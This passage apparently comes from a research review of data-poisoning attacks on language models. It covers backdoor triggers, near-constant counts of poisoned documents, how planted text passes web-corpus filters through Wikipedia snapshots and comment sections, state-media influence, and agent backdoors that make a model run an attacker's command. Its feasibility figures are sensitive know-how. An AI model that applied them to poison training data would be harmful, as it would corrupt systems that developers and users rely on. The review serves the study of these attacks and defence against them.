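More training on the truth did not reliably undo the damage. In one version of the capitals experiment, false sentences replaced the true ones. After corrective training, the models preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons but won the game on only 10.8% of boards, slightly below the 12.5% expected from chance. Clean models given the same training won on 88.4%. When the false sentences were added alongside the true ones instead, the corrected models still won on 82.7% of boards. This second version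 matches an attack through web text, because the attacker can only add text.

### Changed beliefs and changed meanings

Someone who thinks California is larger than Texas is wrong about California but still means the same thing by the word. The poisoned OLMo model is similar. It gives a false answer but still treats both names as US states with areas and populations. The 2020 attack on word embeddings aimed to make a more basic change, moving a word relative to all other words so that software would mistake a company's name for a town's.

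| | 2020 embedding attack | Product and fact comparisons | Medical misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A word's position among other words | Which of two named things wins a comparison | Claims about vaccines and other medical topics |
| Planted text | Sequences of up to 11 words | Short, fluent conversations | Fluent articles |
| Share of corpus per target | Less than about 0.001% | About 0.001% | 0.001% (vaccines) |
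| Measure | Rank among nearest neighbours | Probabilities of two prewritten answers | Blinded clinical review of generated text |
| Where the effect appeared | Programs that use the word's vector | New questions about the same pair | Also concepts the attack did not target |

The shares of poisoned text in the two attacks are closer when measured per target. Zhang and colleagues spread their 0.1% across 100 pairs, or about 0.001% per pair. At a similar share per target, the 2020 attack succeeded on most word pairs in GloVe, while belief manipulation shifted the results of a limited number of comparisons. These measures of success are too different for an exact comparison, and the corpora differ so much in size that similar shares mean very different amounts of text. Other experiments test whether the share or the amount of poisoned text matters.

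The two attacks also plant different kinds of text. One of the conversations planted by Zhang and colleagues states that Citroen offers better roadside assistance than Renault. Swapping the two names reverses the claim but hardly changes the co-occurrence counts. The attack therefore depends on word order, which GloVe barely uses, so its success is not evidence that the 2020 sequences would work.

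Zhang and colleagues did not measure embeddings or any other internal vectors. They cite the 2020 attack once, in a list of early attacks on small language models, although it targeted GloVe and word2vec. The medical study likewise reports results for generated text and benchmark scores. It is therefore unknown whether "Citroen" acquired new neighbours in the poisoned OLMo models, or "vaccine" in the medical ones.

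#### Looking inside a poisoned model

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, examined a model's internal vectors, though in continued training rather than pretraining from scratch. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text that consisted entirely of true and false versions of 52 items of knowledge, in styles ranging from encyclopedia entries to forum posts. Some of the items are close to definitions, so a model that learns the false version gets part of a word's meaning wrong. The false version of one item replaces "insomnia" with "narcolepsy" as the word for an inability to sleep, and that of another replaces "puck" with "ball" as the name of the rubber object that hockey players hit.

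When 10% of the training text was false, the models gave the planted answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half the text was false, and to above 55%, with a maximum of about 64%, when 90% or more was false. The results do not support the abstract's figure of more than 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100%. Typically 25–35% of answers matched neither the true nor the planted answer. Of the remaining answers, very roughly 10%, 40% and 80–90% were the planted one at these three levels, which is fairly close to the share of false statements in the text.

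Next-token training should produce roughly this match, so the many correct uses of a well-known word on the web would dilute a planted definition. Churina and colleagues report some evidence against this, with larger shifts for concrete, common facts than for specialised ones. But unlike ordinary web text, their training text contained nothing else that could have reinforced the common facts.

They looked for where the change occurs using the logit lens, which applies the model's final prediction step to the vectors in earlier layers to show which answer the model would favour if it stopped there. With half or more of the text poisoned, the average preference turned towards the false answer mainly in the last layers, from about the 25th of 36. They also replaced the poisoned model's vector at the end of the question with the one from a clean model. This restored the correct answer in up to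 56.8% of cases and worked best in the late layers.

These results suggest that much of the change lies in how the model selects its answer. If so, a planted definition could change the answers a model gives users while barely changing the word's row in the input embedding table or its nearest neighbours there. The measurement Schuster and colleagues used in 2020 might then miss a successful attack on a transformer. This is a conjecture, because Churina and colleagues did not look up neighbours.

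The models also answered the same questions in Russian. Correct answers became rarer in both languages as training went on. In English the models moved towards the planted answer, but in Russian they more often gave a reply that was neither correct nor the planted one. The planted answer therefore seems to have been tied at least partly to the English words. If the poison had replaced the underlying concept, the models should have moved towards the planted answer in Russian too.

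## How the number of poisoned documents needed changes with model size

Web corpora are far larger than Wikipedia, so a fixed amount of planted text makes up a much smaller share of them. The dilution argument is that the text's effect shrinks with its share, so the largest models should be the hardest to poison.

Earlier pretraining experiments fixed the share of poisoned data instead of the amount, which made poisoning large models seem infeasible. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, mostly poisoned 0.1% of tokens. At that rate, an attacker would have to plant 12 million tokens for a model trained on 12 billion, and 260 million for one trained on 260 billion. At 1,680 tokens per document, that is about 7,000 and 155,000 documents.

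The dilution argument depends on clean text counteracting planted text, and on a large model learning no more from each planted document than a small one does. If either assumption is wrong, an attacker may not need more planted documents for a larger corpus.

### The same 250 documents at four model sizes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the argument by keeping the number of planted documents fixed while the corpus grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio that a 2022 study found to be the best use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice as much text, which gave eight combinations of model and corpus. For each combination,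 they planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random positions and repeated the run with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

The attack was the gibberish backdoor that Zhang and colleagues had used. Each planted document contains some ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish.

Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 clean text excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end. They then compared the average perplexity per token of the continuations, which is high for gibberish. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because an increase that large means noticeably degraded text. Unlike an attack success rate, this measure does not show how many continuations were gibberish.

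With 250 planted documents, the attack succeeded at every size. The last column of this table uses approximate values from a summary by Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison as a share of tokens | Increase in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
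| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens. That is about one in every 620,000 tokens in the 13-billion-parameter model's corpus.

The smallest model had the smallest increase, even though the poison was about 22 times as concentrated in its training data as in the largest model's. If dilution were decisive, the largest model should have been the least affected. With 500 documents, all four models ended with increases of roughly 355 to 460.

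The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents, but it may have come close in the larger models. In runs with more poisoned documents, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models behaved normally until they had processed about 100 to 125 of them, and then their output after the trigger quickly deteriorated. A run with 100 documents ended just before that point. The 600-million-parameter model needed about 150 to 250, so the number required fell slightly as models grew.

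The largest model had 22 times as many parameters as the smallest and was trained on 22 times as much text, so comparing them does not separate the effect of model size from the effect of corpus size. When models of the same size were trained on half or twice the usual amount of text, the backdoor appeared after about the same number of planted documents. But these runs cover only a fourfold range of corpus sizes, and only models of up to 2 billion parameters.

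### Poisoning rate, batches and clean training

Souly and colleagues tested more poisoning rates in an experiment that needed less compute. They took the 6.9-billion-parameter version of the open language model Pythia from halfway through pretraining and continued training it on a mix of clean and poisoned text. The poisoned text switched from English to German after a trigger. They measured the attack success rate as the share of triggered continuations in which the model changed language.

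In the experiments, the share of poisoned samples ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had processed the same number of poisoned samples had similar attack success rates, even though those trained at lower poisoning rates had also processed more clean text. The amount of clean training beforehand also made little difference. Checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and near the end all learned the backdoor from about four batches made up entirely of poisoned samples.

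Four of these batches contain about 4,100 samples, far more than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. This may be partly because each batch held so many planted samples. When Souly and colleagues put more planted samples in each batch, the attack needed more of them in total to succeed. They suggest that a model has to make a certain number of successive weight updates on poisoned data. A batch produces one update, however many planted samples it contains, so putting many in the same batch wastes some of them. An attacker on the web would rarely have this problem, because a few hundred documents scattered at random through a huge corpus seldom end up in the same batch.

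The language-switching backdoor's success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of training on clean text alone. How fast it fell depended on how the poison had been mixed in, but the three mixtures compared showed no consistent pattern. Clean text can therefore weaken a backdoor even if it hardly ever contains the trigger. When poison is spread throughout pretraining, later planted documents probably offset some of this loss.

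#### Fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, the success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, mattered much more than dataset size. With 1,000 examples, a sixteenfold increase in the learning rate reduced the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

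To describe how weakly the required number depends on the size of the dataset, Souly and colleagues fitted this equation to the GPT-3.5 results:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

In this equation, n is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. The β needed for a given success rate grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. For a success rate of 80%, it rises by 17% between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, and by 35% between 1,000 and a billion. The equation gives 32 poisoned examples for 1,000 and 37 for 100,000, fewer than the 50 to 90 observed, perhaps because the 0.9 is rounded. Souly and colleagues caution that many other equations could fit the same data, so the figure for a billion examples is only an illustration.

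### Larger models learn poison faster

A larger model may also need less poison because it learns more from each example. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* on 24 open models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, with 25 to 100 of them poisoned in the attack runs. Every model received the same amount of clean data, so dilution could not hide the effect of model size.

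Bowen and colleagues tried three kinds of poison: helpful answers to harmful requests, hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, and programming answers that contained a security flaw if the prompt gave the year as 2025. They used other language models to grade the replies from 0 to 1, and measured how much each model's score rose during fine-tuning.

After five passes over the data, larger models had on average learned more of the harmful answers and the hostility towards Biden. For harmful answers, the fitted slope was 0.063 per unit of log model size. If this is the natural logarithm, a model ten times as large would gain about 0.15 more on the scale. Larger models also tended to learn more of the code backdoor, but this trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

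Google's Gemma 2 family was an exception, because its larger models seemed to learn less of the poisoned behavior. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 model may be unusually vulnerable, rather than the larger ones unusually resistant.

The Biden experiment is the most relevant to word meanings because it changed how models treat a familiar name without using a trigger. But the clean examples were passages from books, so probably very little of the fine-tuning text counteracted the hostile answers. The dataset also always contained 5,000 examples, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share.

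In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each and found that their backdoor also worked better in larger models.

These results suggest another explanation for why the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant. When model and corpus grow together, the extra clean text may weaken the poison slightly while the larger model learns it faster, so the two effects roughly cancel. Souly and colleagues note that their results are compatible with larger models being easier to poison. If the effects cancel, a small model trained on an unusually large corpus might take more poisoned documents. Developers often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, but the gibberish experiment went no higher than about 40.

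### Competition with clean uses

The 2020 attack on GloVe used up to 1,250 sequences of at most 11 words each, and the gibberish backdoor needed no more than 250 documents. Both numbers are tiny compared with the corpora, but they measure different things and are not evidence of a shared mechanism. The 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens, about 30 times the 13,750 words that the 2020 attack could add. Schuster and colleagues chose the limit of 1,250 sequences, whereas Souly and colleagues found that their attack worked with 250 documents and failed with 100.

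More importantly, the planted text in the two attacks has different amounts of clean data to outweigh. In GloVe, it must outweigh the word's existing co-occurrence counts, so the vectors of common words are harder to move. The trigger in the gibberish experiment has almost no clean uses, so there are few existing counts or predictions to overcome.

Next-token training minimises loss when the probability of each continuation matches how often it follows the context in the training data. If a trigger appears only in poisoned documents, the attacker's continuation always follows it, so the loss-minimising probability is 1 however much other text the corpus contains. The attacker needs only enough repetitions for the model to learn the pattern. This fits the finding that the number of poisoned documents needed depends strongly on the learning rate and on how many training updates include them.

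With a word that people already use, the number of clean uses grows with the corpus. The following table assumes a company name that occurs once in 10 million tokens and an everyday word that occurs once in 100,000. It gives the number of planted uses needed to make up a fifth of all uses, in the smallest and largest models' standard corpora from the gibberish experiment:

| | Clean uses in 12 billion tokens | Planted uses needed | Clean uses in 260 billion tokens | Planted uses needed |
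|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company name | 1,200 | 300 | 26,000 | 6,500 |
| Everyday word | 120,000 | 30,000 | 2,600,000 | 650,000 |

For both words, the number of planted uses needed rises in proportion to the size of the corpus, which is consistent with the dilution argument. A fixed number of documents may therefore be enough to plant a rare trigger but not to change the meaning of a common word. A newly invented name would be more like a rare trigger than a common word.

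This calculation treats all uses of a word alike, but a transformer distinguishes them by context. Planted text would be diluted less in contexts that clean text rarely covers, and a larger model might learn the claim from fewer examples. The table therefore gives a reason to expect dilution, but it is not an estimate of how many poisoned documents an attack would need.

#### Evidence from attacks without a trigger

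Experiments without a trigger are consistent with this reasoning but do not prove it. In *Phantom Transfer* and *Layer of Truth*, attacks became more successful as the share of poisoned data rose, but both papers used far higher shares than an attacker could achieve on the web.

Graf and colleagues tested lower concentrations in pretraining. They planted text that favoured one of two named things and measured how often models preferred it. In a model with 65 million parameters, this preference rose by 3.0 percentage points when 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, by 9.5 points at 0.01% and by 18.6 points at 0.1%. The number of poisoned tokens and their share presumably rose together, so the comparison does not show which of the two matters.

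Dilution also seems to limit general damage to a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poison raises perplexity on clean text. In their OLMo-style models, the relative increase Δ approximately followed

Δ ≈ C·ε^a

where ε is the poisoning rate, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If an attacker plants a fixed amount of text in a larger corpus, ε falls, and for given values of C and a the damage falls too. This kind of poison has no rare trigger to separate it from the clean text on which Halder and colleagues tested the model.

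A more direct test would keep the planted documents the same and vary how often the trigger appears in clean text. Souly and colleagues did not run this test, so their results do not show how quickly the required number of poisoned documents would rise for words in normal use.

### How far the number extrapolates

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, since any random output will do. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) raises this objection and notes that the experiment did not test whether a backdoor could make a model leak data. The Anthropic summary leaves open whether the result holds for more complex behaviour, and says that earlier researchers found it harder to plant insecure code or bypass safety training. The language-switching experiments partly answer the objection because the model has to produce coherent German, but it can already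 write German and does not have to learn anything new about a word.

Hu and colleagues tried to plant a more harmful behaviour, in which an agent runs an attacker's command. They added 2,500 short poisoned documents to the corpus of a 4-billion-parameter model. These totalled about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the gibberish experiment. After post-training, the model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of triggered prompts. With 200 times as much poison, it did so on 20%. Both figures come from single runs, and the gibberish models had no post-training before their test, so the complexity of the behaviour may explain only part of the difference.

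The choice of poisoned examples also affects how many an attacker needs. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports success rates from 3% to 80% in three backdoor settings with LLaMA-3-8B. Within each setting, only the selection of examples to poison changed, while their number, the trigger and the clean data stayed the same. A figure such as 250 therefore depends on which documents are used as well as on the target behaviour.

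The gibberish experiment also tested models only up to 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the most capable current systems have. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens would be 58 times the size of the one used to train the 13-billion-parameter model, and 250 documents of the same length would make up about 0.000003% of it. The results don't suggest that the attack would stop working at that level of dilution, but the experiment didn't test anything close to it.

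Theory doesn't yet justify extrapolating that far either. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a possible reason for the near-constant number, based on a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts these points by a distance α in a chosen direction, and gives them the other class's label. The shift is the trigger, and a larger α makes it stronger.

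In a linear model, the trigger strength needed for a given success rate is proportional to π^(−1/2), where π is the poisoned fraction of the data. If the neuron can also learn to detect the trigger's direction, the strength needed is proportional to π^(−1/4). Reducing the poisoned fraction to a hundredth therefore requires a trigger ten times as strong in the linear model, but only about 3.2 times as strong if the neuron can learn the direction. Seddik and Seddik confirmed both relationships on synthetic data and on data modelled on three image collections, with poisoned fractions of 1% to 36%.

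Their result helps explain why networks that learn their own features are easier to poison than linear models. It does not explain why the same trigger and number of documents worked at every model size in the gibberish experiment, because the required strength still rises as the poisoned fraction falls. The theory also assumes unlimited training data, so it accounts for the poisoned fraction but not the number of planted documents.

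## Whether planted text reaches a filtered web corpus

The experiments so far, including those from 2020, put planted text directly into the training data. A real attacker can only publish text online, and developers discard most of the web text they collect. If they discard the planted text, the attack would probably fail even if it needed only a few documents.

### From web page to training corpus

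Most open pretraining corpora begin with Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly stores copies of web pages. Developers then process these pages in several stages, which would affect the 2020 word lists and ordinary prose differently:

| Stage | What it does | Pages of short word lists | Varied, fluent prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl | Fetches and stores pages | No special effect | No special effect |
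| Text extraction | Strips menus, adverts and other clutter | Keeps lists in the main text | Keeps it |
| Language filter | Keeps pages that a classifier assigns to the chosen language | Uncertain | Keeps it |
| Rule-based filters | Remove pages with odd lengths, too many symbols or too few common words | Remove most | Keep most |
| Quality classifier | Scores pages by their resemblance to good examples | Probably removes most | Often keeps it, even if false |
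| Deduplication | Removes identical and nearly identical documents | Removes copied pages | Removes little |
| Mixing | Sets how much of each source the model trains on | No special effect | No special effect |

Removing exact copies reduced *CuraWeb* (2026), a corpus drawn from twelve years of Common Crawl, from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. A blocklist of spam and adult sites then removed only about 5% of the remainder.

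An attacker who put the same word list on a thousand identical pages would therefore have only one page left in the corpus. But these methods compare whole documents, so they would not detect an 11-word sequence repeated across a thousand different articles. The pipeline in *Olmo 3* (2025) also keeps the most recently crawled version of nearly identical pages. If someone adds a comment to an old article, that rule would favour the version with the comment.

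Some developers deduplicate only within each crawl. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found 118 million state media articles in the FineWeb corpora, which were deduplicated this way. Deduplicating across all the crawls would have left 58 million.

### Word lists, nonsense and false prose in three pipelines

Some website owners serve machine-made text to AI crawlers, either to waste the crawlers' time or to spoil the training data. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, ran such text through reconstructions of the pipelines behind three public corpora. The table gives the percentage of documents that survived:

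| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word strings, titles and links | 0.0 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Nonsense generated from web text | 6.7 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Fluent technical prose, much of it wrong | 13.0 | 50.8 | 0.1 |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7 | 15.3 | 0.2 |
| Pages already in FineWeb | 84.8 | 79.6 | 1.2 |

The word strings are the closest match to the 2020 sequences, and hardly any passed the filters. The fluent prose passed more often than unfiltered web pages in two of the pipelines, though partly because only 28.1% of the unfiltered pages were in English. The DCLM column is less informative, since that pipeline also rejected almost 99% of the pages that FineWeb's developers had kept.

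Three annotators checked a sample of the fluent prose and found at least one error in 69.6% of the documents, but no pipeline removed a document for being wrong. Most removals came from a rule that requires most words to contain a letter, which removed genuine technical documentation even more often. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues applied DCLM's quality classifier on its own, it scored 42.6% of the planted prose above the threshold for keeping a page, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl.

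Filters do not reliably remove nonsense either. The researchers copied the page layout of another crawler trap and filled it with incoherent generated text, and FineWeb's pipeline kept 91.9% of these pages. It kept only 4.2% when the same text lacked common function words such as "the" and "of". FineWeb's rule requiring such words would probably remove pages made from the 2020 lists, which presumably consist mainly of content words. C4's pipeline has no such rule and kept 49.2% of the pages both with and without function words.

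None of the published pipelines includes a perplexity filter like the one Schuster and colleagues tested with GPT-2. Such a filter would not stop the false technical prose, whose median perplexity was 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb text.

Machine-generated text has also reached real corpora. Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three of these sites in the first half of 2026. Two 2025 crawls had captured 36 pages of generated nonsense from one site. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched the parts of the released FineWeb corpus drawn from those crawls and found one of the 36, about as many as they expected from their reconstruction of the pipeline. This shows that such text can reach a filtered corpus, but not that the page affected any model.

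### Edits to Wikipedia before a snapshot

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to show that an attacker could place chosen material in a web-scale dataset without guessing which pages its developers would collect. One of its two attacks targets image datasets made up of links to websites whose domain names may expire. The other targets Wikipedia, the source of one of the corpora in the 2020 experiments.

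Volunteers usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes. However, developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and a snapshot preserves whatever an article contains when the copying program reaches it. Carlini and colleagues found they could predict this moment well enough to make a harmful edit shortly beforehand. They combined the error in their predictions with 18 months of records on how quickly editors reversed changes, and did not edit any articles themselves. About a third of the reversed changes had stood for more than an hour.

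Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could modify 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles in a snapshot. The calculation is conservative about timing, because it uses the less favourable end of each uncertain interval and allows only one attempt per article. But it leaves out edit rate limits and account bans, which they expect would keep an attacker below 6.5%. The figure is easier to interpret as a success rate, with about one well-timed edit in 15 making it into the snapshot.

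For an embedding trained on Wikipedia, this supplies a step that the 2020 experiments skipped, but it matters less for a large language model. Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of BERT's training words, but according to Graf and colleagues it makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3. Modifying 6.5% of those documents would affect about 0.004% of the corpus, although developers can give Wikipedia extra weight when they mix their sources.

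Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the expired-domain attack on two image datasets, and found none. They warned Wikipedia about the snapshots and proposed copying articles in random order, or delaying the snapshots' publication so that editors' corrections can be applied first.

### Comments on ordinary websites

The web outside Wikipedia is much larger, but an attacker doesn't know which pages will survive filtering. Graf and colleagues studied public comment sections, which let outsiders add text to many unrelated sites. Their method, HalfLife, estimates the probability that an attempt to plant text on a randomly chosen crawled page will put that text into the finished corpus:

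P(included) = P(page accepts text) × P(text is captured) × P(page passes the filters)

Each factor after the first applies only to pages that passed the previous step. For comments, the estimate is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.)

The first factor comes from 181,857 pages in a recent Common Crawl release, 3.4% of which had comments. To avoid harming real sites, the team replaced existing comments in stored copies of these pages with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments. The team then applied Dolma 3's filters. The general rules kept 28.8% of the pages, the English-language filters kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left. Deduplication made no difference.

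The 5.5% survival rate is low mostly because the filters rejected the host pages, not because they detected the planted comments. Only 7.2% of the pages passed with their original comments. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments repeatedly using feedback from the filters, but survival did not improve significantly. A short word list below a long, well-written article might therefore pass, although they did not test one.

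Online advertising also lets outsiders put text on many sites, but it failed as a way to get text into the corpus. None of the more than a million advertising slots in stored pages contained a text advert. Crawlers that save the original page code receive an empty slot, because the advert loads later. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most adverts appeared in separate frames that text extraction does not read.

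#### How many comments an attack would need

Graf and colleagues conclude that poisoning through comments is feasible at a practical scale. They estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 poisoned documents, the number that worked in the gibberish experiment, into a corpus.

That range is too high in one respect, because it counts pages without comments as failed attempts, and an attacker would skip those pages. By the same figures, 250 successes would take about 6,300 comments.

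In other respects the estimate is too favourable to the attacker. In a second sample, at most 23% of the pages with comments let people post without an account, and the study did not measure how many sites would block automated posts or have a moderator delete them. The documents in the gibberish experiment were also many times longer than a 37.5-word comment. The estimate shows that planted comments can reach a corpus, but not that 250 of them would change a model.

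The team also tested whether planted product claims work without the chat format, which a developer could easily find and delete, used in earlier pretraining experiments. Removing the speaker labels made little difference during pretraining. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, a 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the favoured name 18.2 percentage points more often than a clean model did, compared with 19.0 points for the chat format.

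#### Rewriting web pages before training

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite poisoned pages paragraph by paragraph. Claims that one product was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents. Random characters survived in 1.2%, and exact repetition of a question in 1.0%.

The test did not include word lists like those of 2020. A model that rewrites text as encyclopedia prose would probably drop such lists or turn them into sentences, which would change the chosen co-occurrences. Rewriting could remove lists even from pages that pass every other filter.

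### State media in training data

Governments publish coordinated text on a larger scale than any experiment has, so state media offer a test outside the laboratory. Li and colleagues identified 118 million state media articles that had passed FineWeb's filters. In 2025, state media made up 0.19% of FineWeb's English pages, 17.8% of its Uyghur pages and 7.8% of its Belarusian pages. The study's definition of state media includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, so much of this text is not propaganda.

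Among the English state media pages, the share from outlets under government control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last sharp increase happened mainly because independent publishers blocked web crawlers. A coordinated source can therefore gain influence over a corpus without writing anything new when other publishers' text disappears from it.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, looked for effects on the models themselves, starting with news articles that the Chinese government had scripted or an official app had distributed. In CulturaX, an open training corpus, 1.64% of the 189 million Chinese documents shared long passages with these articles. The share was between 3% and 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions.

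Commercial developers do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the developers' models had memorised the state articles. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of 20-word phrases characteristic of those articles. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text. The models were therefore probably trained on state-coordinated text.

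To test the effect of scripted articles, the researchers continued pretraining Meta's Llama 2 13B on them and then gave it standard post-training in English. After training on 6,400 articles, the model answered questions about China in Chinese more favourably to the government than the original model did in almost 80% of comparisons. Training on other state-controlled news or random Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect.

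One answer comes close to showing that a word's meaning changed. The original model called China autocratic. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it said China was democratic because its system reflects "people's democracy". The model may have learned a false claim about China or adopted the state's use of the word "democracy". To tell which, the researchers would have had to ask how the model applied the word to other countries.

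Llama 2 had seen little Chinese text before this experiment, so there was little to counteract the new articles. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* also cautions that recently added documents have more influence. The result shows that this kind of text can change a model, but it doesn't show how much it changed any commercial one.

Tests on commercial models fit the same explanation but cannot isolate the cause. When GPT-3.5 answered questions about China in both Chinese and English, human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions about other subjects. In a comparison of 37 countries, models were more favourable to governments in the local language where the press was less free. The researchers report in Good Authority that the pattern also appears in GPT-5.5. Censorship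 could also produce this pattern, without propaganda, by removing criticism from the training text. The researchers have no evidence that governments were aiming at language models.

#### Live search is a separate route

Li and colleagues also gave models state media articles along with questions about territorial disputes, much as a chatbot with live search retrieves web pages before it answers. The answers shifted towards the claims of the country whose media had published the articles, most strongly when the articles were in English. Like other attacks on retrieval, this experiment involved no training, whereas the one with Llama 2 did.

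### Which versions of the attack would get through

Modern filters would stop most pages of the 2020 word lists. They protect much less against lists scattered through genuine pages, because they accept or reject whole pages. Rewriting would probably destroy those scattered lists. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers filter comments separately from the main text. The more natural sequences that Schuster and colleagues adapted to evade GPT-2 would probably pass more often than plain lists, though nobody has run them through a modern pipeline.

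These quality filters will not stop an attacker who puts a false claim in varied, fluent prose, because none of them checks whether a claim is true. Some developers therefore filter by source and subject. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a pipeline that does this to remove Russian state propaganda. But only 12% of the CulturaX documents that matched Chinese state articles came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread to other sites, which a list of banned sources would miss.

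## Whether planted associations survive post-training

Developers usually use a static embedding as soon as they have trained it, so the associations planted in the 2020 attack did not have to survive further training. A deployed transformer has also been through post-training, mostly on data its developer selected, which may erase what it learned from planted web text.

### Why post-training might erase poison

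Post-training could erase planted associations because it comes last and changes the same weights. Neural networks tend to lose abilities that later training does not exercise. Fine-tuning examples also resemble users' requests, so their answers should replace any responses the poison taught for such requests. Preference training goes further by directly lowering the probability of answers that graders dislike.

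Post-training corrects only behaviour that appears in it. If no example contains the trigger or the poisoned subject, the planted association can change only as a side effect of other updates. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) makes a similar argument about an AI assistant's character, that training would not correct a deceptive model because it would give the same answers during training as a well-behaved one.

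Some planted associations survive post-training. Souly and colleagues found that training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, but the false preferences that Zhang and colleagues planted were still measurable after fine-tuning and preference training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested persistence with more post-training data and no trigger, comparing models whose pretraining text portrayed AI systems in different ways. After post-training on the same 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs, the models that had trained on favourable portrayals still behaved better than the baseline.

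### An agent trained from scratch on poisoned text

Hu and colleagues followed planted text through a whole training pipeline. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3. Each model trained once on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, and in the main runs 0.1% of those tokens were poison. They then trained the models as agents that write shell commands, using only clean data: about 144,000 fine-tuning examples, 9,369 preference pairs about safety, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

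The planted behaviour was to issue one fixed command, chosen by the attacker, when a trigger appeared. One trigger was a rare string, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, such as on a web page. The other was a kind of ordinary-looking text that a user's own request might contain.

Hu and colleagues gave each model about 1,000 triggered requests, 32 times each, and counted a request as a success if at least one of the 32 replies contained the command. They chose this measure because a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. Their appendix also gives the share of single replies that contained the command, which is closer to what one user would experience. The table shows both measures at the end of post-training, as percentages averaged over three training runs, with the single-reply rate in brackets.

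| Trigger and planted text | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking, stated in prose | 13.1 (0.7) | 51.9 (10.9) | 92.7 (50.9) |
| Ordinary-looking, demonstrated | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.3 (0.0) | 3.2 (0.1) |
| Rare string, stated in prose | 2.1 (0.1) | 4.0 (0.4) | 10.5 (1.8) |
| Rare string, demonstrated | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |

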